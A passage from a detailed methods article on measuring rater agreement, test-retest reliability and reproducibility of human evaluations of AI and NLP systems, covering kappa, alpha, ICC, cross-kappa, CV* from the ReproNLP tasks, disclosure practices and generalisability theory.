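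A universal minimum doesn't account for how common each category is or how a team will use the labels. In the second example, where about 2 per cent of replies are unsafe, the raters would have to mislabel fewer than one reply in 200 to reach a kappa of 0.80. In WS353, the reliability of single ratings was just under 0.6, yet their means were very reliable. A low coefficient is a serious problem for a team that collects one label per item, but a less serious one for a team that averages many. However, describing 0.3 as normal for toxicity doesn't make a single toxicity label more dependable.

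### Agreement among experts grading AI systems

Experts do not necessarily agree with each other more than crowd workers do. In recent evaluations, agreement among experts ranges from nearly perfect to barely above chance, and it seems to depend heavily on what they are judging.

The highest agreement figures come from narrow criteria that a reply either meets or fails. In *MKA* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional tasks, three raters with relevant knowledge gave pass or fail verdicts on each criterion. Pairs of raters agreed 99.8 per cent of the time, with Fleiss' kappa of 0.996. The ten physicians in the German study, who could see a reference answer, agreed on 84.1 per cent of verdicts. When the same physicians rated how difficult the questions were, alpha was only 0.208.

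That study also contains a real case of the prevalence problem. The physicians agreed more often about the answers of Gemma 3 4B (89.1 per cent) than about those of the larger Gemma 3 27B (82.9 per cent). Yet kappa was lower for the smaller model (0.618 against 0.656), because only about 14 per cent of its answers were correct. Philipp and colleagues left out verdicts on which a physician abstained. Physicians abstained more often as questions got harder, so the coefficients probably overstate their agreement slightly.

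Raters can disagree even when they apply written criteria. In OpenAI's HealthBench, doctors judge whether chatbot replies meet criteria such as referring an emergency to hospital. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements and found that the doctors disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases. Since 77 per cent of all verdicts were passes, two verdicts drawn at random would differ about 35 per cent of the time, so chance-corrected agreement is only about 0.4.

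Raters find it even harder to agree on overall comparisons. For *GDPval* (2025), experts ranked documents and other work from their own occupation, made by people and by AI systems. They spent more than an hour on each comparison and agreed 71 per cent of the time, which would correspond to a kappa of about 0.42 if each comparison had two equally likely outcomes. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts scored add-on skills for AI agents used in medical research. They gave the same rank to 37.3 per cent of the skills, and their scores differed by 13.8 points on average.

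For numerical scores like these, researchers often report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variance in the ratings that comes from differences between the items. It was 0.30 for the two experts. The ICC can be calculated for a single rater or for the average of a panel, and the panel's figure can be much higher. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions. On one scale, the ICC was 0.20 for a single expert and 0.79 for the average of 15, although only eight to ten experts had rated each session. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports values of 0.748 to 0.940 for the average of five experts. These correspond to about 0.37 to 0.76 for a single expert, and the single-expert values are fairer to compare with a study that reports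 ICCs for single raters.

Some of the lowest figures for agreement between raters come from mental health. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales after a 90-minute training session. The single-rater ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Ratings diverged more for replies about suicidal thoughts, where the stakes were higher, than for replies about attention-deficit disorder.

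Agreement was lowest on the "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" scale, with an alpha of −0.203. A fixed difference in strictness between the psychiatrists is enough to explain the negative value. One gave 92 per cent of replies a 2, while another used 3, 4 and 5. Alpha is negative when two ratings of the same reply differ more, on average, than two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Here the random pairs often come from the same psychiatrist and lie close together, whereas two ratings of the same reply always come from different psychiatrists. Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low. The ICC of 0.087 is evidence against this, because it would be negative if the psychiatrists had ranked the replies in opposite orders.

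Interviews showed why the two psychiatrists differed. The strict one gave high scores only to replies that reminded users they were talking to an AI. The lenient one was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement cannot resolve such a conflict of values. It could still separate the two standards if raters recorded whether a reply says it comes from an AI and, as a separate label, whether it recommends professional help. Raters would probably agree on both.

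### The same rater on a second occasion

Agreement between raters depends on both lasting differences, such as strictness or values, and momentary ones, such as a slip of attention. Test-retest reliability isolates the momentary differences. The rater, the items and the instructions stay the same, so a changed label must come from something that varies within the person. Test-retest reliability therefore fits the stricter interpretation of repeatability, with one rater as the operator.

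A test-retest figure is hard to interpret without the interval between tests, because raters may remember their first answers after five minutes, and their opinions can change over a year. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) found two language studies that had varied the interval. One compared a week, two weeks and a month, and the other compared gaps from a few minutes to a few days. In both, raters contradicted themselves more often as the gap grew.

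Few language researchers measure how consistently a single rater labels the same items. Abercrombie and colleagues searched a repository of more than 80,000 papers and found 56 that reported this, over half of them on machine translation. Fifteen of the 56 did not give enough information to work out the time between repeated labels, and most of the others had repeated the items within the same session.

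They also ran an experiment in which sixteen crowd workers labelled 200 short texts, then labelled them again two weeks later. The four tasks were detecting offensive language, judging sentiment, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another and whether a word refers to something. Raters repeated their own label 74.2 per cent of the time and matched another rater's label 66.7 per cent of the time, so they contradicted themselves about three quarters as often as they contradicted each other. Earlier raters had disagreed on these texts, so ordinary items would probably produce fewer changes. But an earlier study of hate speech, also with crowd workers, found nearly the same self-agreement, 74.5 per cent.

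Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that the two measures together would explain disagreement. Raters who differ from each other but stick to their own labels would indicate a subjective item, and raters who also contradict themselves would indicate an ambiguous one. Two researchers then classified the items by reading them, but their classifications were not significantly related to the measured pattern. This could be evidence against the theory, or the classifications could be unreliable, since kappa between the two researchers was only 0.47 on one task and 0.26 or less on the other three.

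A lenient criterion can make raters look more stable than they are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar pairs of AI replies were on a five-point scale. Alpha between raters was 0.329 for similarity of meaning, but when raters saw some pairs again after a delay, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Random ratings would fall that close 52 per cent of the time, so the result is good but less impressive than perfect consistency. A rater with a fixed habit, such as always clicking "safe", will also have perfect test-retest agreement whether or not they are paying attention.

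### Errors that the coefficients miss

Agreement between raters and the consistency of each rater can both be high even when all the raters share a bias. An overall coefficient also doesn't identify which rater is responsible for a disagreement. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters judged how far chatbots had recognised that a user was delusional, with an alpha of 0.761. Pairwise comparisons showed that three of the raters agreed closely (weighted kappas of 0.91 to 0.95), while the fourth gave higher ratings and agreed with the others at only about 0.69. Taking the median of the four ratings removes most of the fourth rater's influence. This is sensible if the fourth rater was wrong, but the comparisons don't establish whether that rater or the other three were wrong.

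The coefficients are also a poor guide to the uncertainty of a system's score. In the second example, where kappa was 0.23, each rater called five replies unsafe that the other called safe, so the disagreements cancelled out and both raters reported that 93 per cent of replies were safe. Suppose instead that one rater had called all ten disputed replies unsafe. That rater would report that 88 per cent were safe, and the other 98 per cent. Alpha would stay at 0.24 and kappa would rise slightly, to 0.26, even though the chatbot's score would now depend on which rater the company hired.

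## Repeating the whole data collection

Coefficients of agreement compare labels from a single collection. Raters who work on the same task in the same month often share a country, a platform and a way of reading the instructions, and the next group of raters may not share any of these. Wong and colleagues compared the labels that raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur gave to the same videos of faces. For "contentment", kappa was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, so either group on its own would have looked fairly reliable. Between raters from different cities, kappa was −0.03, no better than chance.

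### Agreement between two collections

To measure this, Wong and colleagues extend Cohen's kappa to pairs of raters from different collections. Suppose the chatbot company gets R labels for each of n replies in one collection and S labels for each in another. It pairs every label in the first collection with every label that the same reply received in the second. That makes nRS pairs, and the share that differ is the observed disagreement. For the expected disagreement, it pairs every label in the first collection with every label in the second, whichever replies they belong to, which makes n²RS pairs. Cross-kappa, written κx, is then

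κx = 1 − (observed disagreement between collections / expected disagreement between collections)

Cross-kappa is low whenever raters are noisy, even if nothing has changed between the collections. Wong and colleagues therefore also divide it by the agreement within each collection:

normalised κx = κx / √(agreement within the first × agreement within the second)

The idea comes from a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 for correlations weakened by measurement error.

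For example, suppose any rater from the company's usual pool has an 80 per cent chance of calling each of 50 replies unsafe, and a 20 per cent chance for each of another 50. Two raters disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of replies, against 50 per cent if the company shuffles the labels, so agreement is 1 − 0.32/0.50 = 0.36, which is poor by the usual thresholds. The company then repeats the collection with new raters who have the same tendencies. A rater from the first collection and one from the second also disagree on 32 per cent of replies, so cross-kappa is 0.36 too. Normalising it gives 0.36/√(0.36 × 0.36) = 1, which indicates perfect replication even though the labels are noisy. The table compares this pool with three others the company might have used.

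| Second pool of raters | Agreement within it | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tendencies as the first pool | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Opposite tendencies on 4 replies, 2 from each group | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| Opposite tendencies on 50 replies, 25 from each group | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stricter, with chances of 90 and 30 per cent | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.98 |

Agreement within the second pool is almost the same in every row, so it cannot reveal which of these things happened.

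If five raters vote on each reply, even the perfect replica would reach the opposite verdict on about 11 of the 100 replies, because the majority in each collection follows the pool's tendency only about 94 per cent of the time. Normalising removes this noise from the comparison but not from the verdicts. The normalised value also hardly reflects how strict the raters are. In the last row, it barely changes even though the share of unsafe labels rises from 50 to 60 per cent, which would matter a great deal to the company.

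### Four million judgements of faces

Wong and colleagues applied both measures to four million judgements from Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. Raters watched short videos of faces and, from a list of about 30 emotions, ticked every one they saw. The videos, platform and task layout were the same in each city. The table gives kappa within each city for the five emotions analysed in detail, then the normalised cross-kappa for each pair of cities.

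| Emotion | Mexico City | Kuala Lumpur | Budapest | Mexico City and Budapest | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | Kuala Lumpur and Budapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Sadness | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Contentment | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.85 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Awe | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Contemplation | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

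Raters in Kuala Lumpur had the highest agreement with each other on all five emotions, but they agreed little with raters elsewhere on contentment, awe and contemplation. They may have shared a way of understanding or using those words that the other raters did not. Wong and colleagues warn that when a crowd agrees much more than a trusted group of raters does, the cause may be collusion or guidelines that oversimplify the task.

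Mexico City and Budapest show the reverse. Their raters barely agreed about awe within each city (0.12) or between cities (0.08), yet the normalised value is 0.69. Most of the disagreement between the cities was noise also present within each city.

When agreement is this low, normalised values change a lot with small differences in cross-kappa. The 0.90 for contemplation comes from dividing a cross-kappa of 0.070 by 0.079, and a cross-kappa of 0.050 would have given 0.64. Wong and colleagues provide no confidence intervals. They attribute the differences in agreement to the rater pools, because the rest of the set-up was the same, but they compare only one collection per city. Two crowds in Kuala Lumpur might also have differed, so some of the gap between cities could be ordinary variation between crowds. An error bar calculated from one city's labels would not have shown the gap, because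 such calculations assume that all raters come from the same population.

Inel and colleagues analysed a fourth collection of the face labels, from an international pool of raters. Its overall agreement was 0.13, compared with 0.23 to 0.50 in the three cities.

They also provide a real example of noisy labels that replicate well. Groups of 15 raters watched short news videos and selected the relevant people, places, organisations and events. Alpha was only 0.25 to 0.44. Each task ran three times, at least three months apart. The share of raters who selected each concept had a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.91 between rounds. For organisations, the average alpha of 0.28 implies a reliability of about 0.86 for the combined labels of 15 raters, and the rounds correlated at 0.85 to 0.87. The rounds were therefore about as similar as random differences between raters would allow. Some of the similarity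 may come from people who took part more than once, which the rules permitted.

### How far the score moves

Cross-kappa compares the labels of individual items. A company that publishes one score also needs to know how much that score would change if the data collection were repeated. Belz adapts the VIM's definitions of repeatability and reproducibility to measure this. Every measurement has a list of conditions, each with a name and a value, such as "instructions: version 2".

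Belz's procedure measures repeatability first. A team fixes the conditions, obtains the score at least twice and calculates the spread. If the spread is too wide, the team looks for a condition that varied unnoticed, adds it to the list of fixed conditions and tries again. The team then changes a condition on purpose, such as the pool of raters, and measures the spread again. The baseline helps the team judge how much variation the change caused. For the British Museum's neck ring, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) was 0.11 for the pocket scale and 0 for the bench scale, but 0.52 for the readings of both together. Most of the variation therefore came from changing the scale.

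Belz estimates the effect of a changed condition by subtracting the baseline coefficient from the new one. This understates the effect, because the variances of independent contributions add. If the baseline is 3 and the new coefficient is 5, the changed condition contributes about √(5² − 3²) = 4, rather than 2.

Reproduction studies usually have very few results to work with, so Belz corrects the coefficient for small samples:

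CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × 100 × s*/mean

Here n is the number of results, and s* is the standard deviation, corrected for its tendency to be too low in small samples.

Belz's main example is a program that grades essays by language learners. Its developers reported an F1 score of 0.726. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a program finds more of the members of a category and wrongly includes fewer other things. Four other teams obtained seven more scores for the program: 0.680, 0.680, 0.722, 0.728, 0.680, 0.732 and 0.681. The mean of all eight is 0.7036 and s* is 0.02605, which is 3.70 per cent of the mean. Multiplying this percentage by 1 + 1/32 gives a CV* of 3.82.

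The eight scores behind that figure fall into two groups, with four at about 0.68 and four between 0.722 and 0.732. One team obtained 0.680 when it ran the original code directly on a Mac and 0.722 when it ran the same code in a container, which packages the code with a fixed set of supporting software. A record of the conditions reveals such a cause, which the coefficient alone does not show.

Human evaluations tend to vary more. When a second group of raters judged Dutch football reports written by a program, CV* was 13.2 for clarity and 16.4 for fluency. The raters used a scale of 1 to 7. Belz subtracted 1 from each score before calculating CV*, because dividing by the mean makes the result depend on where the scale starts. Without the subtraction, the figures would have been 11.0 and 13.5.

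Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, use QRA++, an extended version of the method. It applies CV* to single scores, correlations to sets of scores, and coefficients such as alpha to labels. For findings, it uses the share of pairwise rankings, such as "program A beats program B", that a repeat confirms. They call a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to 30 medium, and anything higher poor. These bands reflect the results of past human evaluations, not how much error a particular user can tolerate.

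With only two scores, CV* is easy to interpret because it is almost exactly the difference between them as a percentage of their mean. However, subtracting the lowest possible score does not fully remove its dependence on where zero lies. In one evaluation, raters ranked two summarising programs first or second. The average ranks were 1.38 and 1.57 in the original, and 1.27 and 1.33 in a repeat, which gives a mean CV* of 43 after subtracting 1 from each. Reporting how often each program came first would have given about 30 from the same votes. The problem is worse for counts near zero, since any pair consisting of zero and a positive number has a CV* of 199.4, whether the other count is 1 or 1,000.

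### What happened when labs repeated published evaluations

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* that about 5 per cent of human evaluations in language research can be repeated from what their authors published, and about 20 per cent with the authors' help. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) describe selecting experiments for ReproHum, a project in which labs around the world repeat one another's evaluations. Only 13 per cent of the papers they examined had enough obtainable information and low enough barriers to be candidates. All but one of those they then selected had flaws that made it questionable whether the experiments were worth repeating, and the project had to change its design.

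*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* reports flaws in at least one experiment from every paper selected. Some code loaded the wrong outputs for raters to judge, some researchers excluded participants without a proper rule, and some published figures did not match the data. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) reports that two labs recalculated the scores for an evaluation of fact-checking explanations from the original raw responses. Neither lab's scores matched the published ones or the other lab's. The paper for another evaluation showed its scores only in a bar chart, so the lab that repeated the work measured the bars by counting pixels.

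ReproHum at first tried to recreate every detail of the original experiments. It later gave this up as unfeasible, reasoning that a good evaluation should be robust to minor differences. When a detail was missing, the coordinators agreed on a substitute that both labs repeating the experiment would use.

The ReproGen shared tasks of 2021 and 2022 had already invited labs to repeat human evaluations, and the ReproNLP series continued this work from 2023 to 2025. The ReproNLP results cover 26 sets of evaluations. By the QRA++ bands, reproducibility was good for 8 sets, medium for 13 and poor for 5. The table shows ten of these sets. Coefficients based on one repeat are not strictly comparable with those based on two.

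| What raters judged | Raters in the original and each repeat | Mean CV* | Pairwise rankings confirmed by each repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of translated summaries | 7, 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Clarity of generated texts | 60, 60 | 3.4 | 12 of 15 |
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning | Unknown, 120, 120 | 4.1 | 6 of 6; 6 of 6 |
| Readability of questions about children's stories | 5, 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
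| Fluency of scientific definitions | 2, 2, 2 | 26.9 | 3 of 3; 3 of 3 |
| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 3, 3, 3 | 28.2 | 3 of 3; 1 of 3 |
| Whether restyled sentences kept the meaning | 6, 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 4, 4, 4 | 55.5 | 12 of 21; 18 of 21 |
| Errors in scientific definitions | 2, 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |
| Number of repetitions in generated texts | 2, 2 | 149.7 | 11 of 15 |

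Repeating an evaluation often changed the scores but preserved the rankings. Fluency scores for the scientific definitions fell by as much as 0.8 points on a four-point scale, but every repeat put the three programs in the same order. The new raters were mostly just stricter. Across the 22 repeats by ReproHum labs in the 2024 and 2025 results, 116 of 154 pairwise rankings (75 per cent) held, whereas about half would hold by chance. Rankings probably hold less often in the field as a whole, because these were evaluations whose authors had agreed to take part and supplied detailed information.

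Other results changed substantially. The original evaluation of scientific definitions found errors in 16, 33 and 67 per cent of the definitions from three programs, counting an error only if both raters found one. The repeat found errors in 57, 51 and 54 per cent. Belz and colleagues then had language models judge the same definitions, and the models' scores correlated with the original results at 0.98. This is some evidence that the repeat was the outlier, though the models and the original raters could have made the same mistakes.

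A single repeat can therefore mislead as easily as a single original. In the evaluation of meeting summaries, raters originally gave the reference summaries an average of 4.70 out of 5. One repeat gave them 2.40 and the other 4.60. A reader who saw only the first repeat would think the original had failed to replicate, but the second repeat confirmed 18 of the original's 21 rankings. Each group had only four raters. Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) point out that identical experiments can produce different results because they sampled different items or raters, or because somebody ran one of them badly. Two conflicting results are not enough to show which of these explains the difference.

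More raters seem to help. CV* was below 23 in 13 of the 14 evaluations with at least seven raters. Average CV* was also lower when raters compared outputs than when they scored each output directly (16.4 against 23.1). Comparisons have an advantage because a strict group of raters cannot lower every program's score at once. But the evaluations differed in subject and difficulty, so these patterns do not show what caused the better results. Both of the least reproducible evaluations asked raters to count things, and at least one of them looks less reproducible than it was because of how CV* treats counts near zero.

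Changes in labels also affect the scores of AI systems. One team relabelled a dataset of Malayalam comments by sentiment. The number of comments with "mixed feelings" rose from 70 to 144, while the number marked as not being in Malayalam fell from 177 to 89. When the team trained two classifiers on the old labels and again on the new ones, their F1 scores changed, with mean CV* values of 48 and 24. Belz and Thomson report that the same classifier scored higher both times.

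### What researchers disclose

Papers still usually omit information needed to repeat their evaluations. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from language-research conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long generated texts. It checked each paper for 20 details needed to repeat or interpret the evaluation. The median paper reported 7, only five papers reported more than 13, and none reported all 20.

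| Detail | Papers reporting it (per cent) |
|---|---|
| What raters judged | 98 |
| Number of items | 85 |
| Number of raters | 77 |
| Guidelines for raters | About 50 |
| Agreement between raters | 46 |
| Recruitment platform | 35 |
| Pay | 29 |
| Procedures to ensure quality | 22 |
| Statistical measures such as confidence | 9 |
| Data filtering, such as attention checks | 6 |

Among papers that gave the numbers, the median evaluation had three raters and 170 items. No paper chose its number of items using a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample a study needs to detect a given difference.

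Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of a detail, so fewer papers than they counted would have contained enough detail to repeat the work. Their percentages are also based on human labels, which contain errors. In a check on five papers, kappa was 0.51 for yes-or-no questions, although their paper gives 0.54 elsewhere.

Interest in the problem has grown. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers about evaluation methods and found that the share addressing reproducibility rose from 1.7 per cent up to 2021 to 15 per cent in 2022–2024, though the counts are small (about 3 papers out of 177 and 12 out of 80). ACL and NeurIPS, two leading conferences, use their submission checklists to ask authors for the instructions they gave participants and what they paid them. Mei and colleagues' figures suggest that many authors still leave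 both out of their papers.

Belz's starter list of conditions for human evaluations covers the definition of the measurand, the form of the judgement, the rule for combining responses, the items, the instructions, the interface and quality checks. It does not list the raters separately, although the three-city study shows how much they can matter. The list below adds the raters, the details Mei and colleagues looked for, and information whose absence caused problems in practice.

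| Condition | What to disclose | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand | The name and full definition of what raters judge | A question about "readability" also asked about grammar and clarity |
| Items | The exact outputs, how the team selected and processed them, and any context shown | Code loaded the wrong outputs |
| Task | Instructions, examples, training, response options, screenshots and the order of items | Screen layout changed the share of tweets that raters marked as hate speech |
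| Raters | Their number, labels per item, items per rater, platform, country, language, qualifications and pay | Raters in Kuala Lumpur and Mexico City used "contentment" differently |
| Dates | When raters gave their labels, and whether anyone took part twice | Ratings of famous names in WS353 changed over nearly 20 years |
| Quality checks | Tests, exclusion rules, when the team set them, and how many raters and labels it removed | Researchers excluded participants without a proper rule |
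| Scoring | How labels become a score, including ties and the ends of the scale | One program's error rate was 16 per cent if both raters had to find an error and 38 per cent if one was enough |
| Data and code | Every label, with its item and an anonymous code for the rater, and the scripts that produce the scores | Two labs could not recalculate published scores |
| Repeats | The results of any repeats, and which conditions changed | Without a second collection in each city, the ordinary gap between crowds is unknown |

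Rater codes are easy to overlook. In WS353, for example, the same code may not refer to the same person in both sets of pairs. If codes are consistent, anyone with the labels can estimate how much of their variation comes from particular raters.

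## Separating variation due to items, raters and occasions

Generalisability theory splits the variation in a set of labels into parts due to items, raters, occasions and their combinations. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published the first full account in 1972, for educational and psychological tests. Classical test theory puts all variation except real differences into a single error term. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains how the newer theory separates the sources of that error, which lets a team see which one to reduce.

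### A label as a sum

Suppose three raters score four of the chatbot's replies for harmfulness, from 0 to 10.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Reply 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Reply 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Reply 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The theory treats each label as a sum:

label = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + interaction + residual

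The overall mean is 5. Reply 2 averages 4, so its item effect is −1, and rater A averages 4, so A's rater effect is also −1. Adding both effects to the mean gives an expected score of 3 for A's rating of reply 2. A gave it 2, and the remaining −1 is interaction plus residual. Interaction is a rater's lasting tendency to see a particular item differently, perhaps because the rater knows the subject. The residual is everything else, such as a slip of attention.

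A variance component measures how much one of these effects varies. To estimate the components, the company first calculates three mean squares:

- Items: the squared item effects add up to 10. Multiplying by the three raters and dividing by 3 (one less than the number of replies) gives 10.
- Raters: the squared rater effects add up to 2. Multiplying by the four replies and dividing by 2 (one less than the number of raters) gives 4.
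- Leftovers: the squared differences between the actual and predicted labels add up to 6. Dividing by 3 × 2 gives 1.

Even if all four replies were equally harmful, their averages would differ a little, because the leftovers don't cancel out exactly. The formulas in Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter on reliability therefore subtract the leftover mean square:

item variance = (10 − 1)/3 = 3

rater variance = (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75

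interaction and residual = 1

Real differences between replies account for 63 per cent of the total variance, differences in rater strictness for 16 per cent, and the remainder for 21 per cent. These are rough estimates, since another three raters could easily give a very different rater variance. Brennan recommends using many raters and items for this reason.

### What each design can separate

Each rater scored each reply only once, so the company can't tell how much of the leftover variance is lasting interaction and how much is momentary noise. Suppose the raters score the replies again two weeks later, and the squared difference between a rater's two scores for the same reply averages 0.8. Each score contributes half of that, so momentary noise has a variance of 0.4 and lasting interaction has the other 0.6. This assumes that the raters did not all become stricter or more lenient between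 the two sessions, because such a shift would add a component for occasions.

If the company had hired three new raters for each reply, it could still have estimated the item variance, but it could not have told a strict rater from one who disliked that particular reply. Rater variance and residual variance would have merged into a single component of 0.75 + 1 = 1.75. A team that has every rater score every item can calculate what this other design would give. Brennan shows that the reverse is impossible, because the team cannot separate the merged components afterwards.

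| Design | What it can separate | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Every rater labels every item once | Items and raters | Lasting interaction and momentary noise |
| Every rater labels every item on several occasions | Items, raters, occasions and lasting interaction | Momentary noise and any reaction specific to one rater, item and occasion |
| New raters for each item | Items | Strictness, interaction and noise |
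| Each rater has a separate batch of items | Differences between batches | A strict rater and a batch of harmful replies |
| One rater labels every item once | Nothing | Real differences between items, the rater's own reading of them and noise |

Collecting all the labels on one occasion can make them look more reliable than they are. For example, if raters work on the day after a widely reported poisoning, they may all judge replies about household chemicals more harshly than usual, which adds to the item variance. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one" and shows that it arises whenever a study has a single occasion, question or rater. Larger samples don't solve it, and neither do repeat studies that each use a single occasion, if the team analyses them separately and averages the results. A smaller additional study can help if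 it covers at least two occasions, so the company could have the same raters relabel 50 of its replies a month later.

### When raters disagree about the systems

Comparing several AI systems adds another source of variation. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), eight language models used one to five emojis to summarise the emotion in each of 290 Bangla sentences. Three fluent speakers each rated every summary from 1 to 5, which gave 6,960 ratings.

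Differences in raters' strictness accounted for 29.1 per cent of the random variation, their reactions to particular sentences for 22.9 per cent, and differences between sentences for 7.3 per cent. Another 32.6 per cent was residual. On a related measure that includes the systems, raters accounted for 22.1 per cent of all variation and the choice of system for 0.7 per cent.

Differences in the raters' strictness had little effect on the comparison, because all three raters judged all eight systems. But the raters also favoured different systems, and this did affect the comparison. One rater's scores rose by about a third of a point for each extra emoji, while another's hardly changed. Claude 3 Haiku came third overall, but would have come first without one of the raters and last without another. When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only summaries with the same number of emojis, Gemini 2.0 Flash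 rose from sixth place to first.

Whether the systems differed significantly depends on whom the three raters represent. An F ratio compares the variation between systems with the variation expected from chance, and should be near 1 if the systems are equally good. The residual is the right measure of chance variation for finding out which systems these three people preferred. It gives a ratio of 18.62, and 19 of the 28 pairs of systems differed significantly. Finding out what Bangla speakers in general would prefer requires a comparison with the raters' disagreement about the systems, which gives a ratio of 0.59 and no significant difference between any pair.

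Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would need 27 raters, and that with only three, no number of extra sentences would be enough. They are right about the sentences, but the figure of 27 is doubtful. An F ratio below 1 means that the systems' averages differed by less than the raters' disagreement alone would be expected to produce. Brennan's formulas then give a negative estimate of the variance between systems, which researchers conventionally replace with zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) does for automated essay scoring. If the estimate is zero, the data give no reason to expect a reliable ranking from any number of raters.

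### From ratings to categories

A verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" is not a sum of numbers, so Chew and colleagues apply the same idea to the chance that a label is wrong. They add the effects on the scale of log-odds, where the odds are the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error:

log-odds of an error = baseline + item difficulty + rater tendency + momentary noise

The logistic function converts the total back into a probability. Adding a number x to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^x. If the baseline odds are 0.22, the probability of an error is 18 per cent. An item with a difficulty of 0.74 multiplies the odds by e^0.74, or about 2.1, which raises the probability to 32 per cent.

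In a model of errors, item variance means that raters make more mistakes on some items than on others, whereas in the table of harm scores it reflected real differences between replies, which the company wants to measure. Researchers also need correct labels before they can count errors. Some models estimate each item's correct label and difficulty together from the raters' labels alone, but the results depend on assumptions about how raters make mistakes.

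Chew and colleagues also allow an item to have several correct labels by adding a term for each rater's interpretation of each item. In one example, one rater labels the remark "You're being ridiculous" offensive on both occasions, and another labels it inoffensive on both. Each rater is consistent, but they have different thresholds. In another example, "Whatever you say, boss", both raters consider sarcasm offensive, but one repeatedly fails to notice it, which is an error by that rater's own standard. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence of what raters believe as well as the labels they give.

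### Asking raters to judge their own labels

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) collected such evidence for natural language inference, a task in which raters decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four raters, made up of Master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, labelled 500 items. They could give an item more than one label, and wrote a sentence explaining each.

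At least a month later (Chew and colleagues say two months), the same raters saw all the explanations for each item, without names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. They accepted 89 per cent of their own explanations, and a majority of the other three raters accepted 83 per cent.

In one item, the text says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and raters had to decide whether the claim that they can cost as much as $5 follows from the text, contradicts it, or neither. Two raters chose "neither" because the text gives no maximum. A third chose "follows" but later rejected that answer, as did the other three. The fourth chose "contradicts" and also rejected that answer later, although two of the others accepted the fourth rater's explanation for it.

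Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if its raters later reject all the explanations they gave for it. This is a sensible way to find slips, but it is not a pure test of repeatability, because the raters judged explanations instead of labelling the items again, and a good argument from somebody else could have changed their minds.

Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers removed labels that the raters who gave them had later rejected, and to 0.69 when they kept only labels that a majority of the other raters accepted. The last increase is expected, because that rule removes labels that other raters disagree with. Even after raters had rejected their own mistakes, items still had an average of 1.5 different labels.

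### Does this task have one truth or several?

Chew and colleagues analysed these data under two definitions of truth. Under consensus truth, the correct label is the one whose explanations received the most acceptances. Under self-judged truth, a label is wrong if the rater later rejected their own explanation for it. The table gives the standard deviation of each effect on the log-odds scale, then the factor by which ambiguity multiplied the odds of an error.

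| | Consensus truth | Self-judged truth |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Raters | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Trials | 0.22 | Not estimated |
| Ambiguous items | × 9.05 | × 0.68 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that several individual truths describe this task better than a single shared one, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks.

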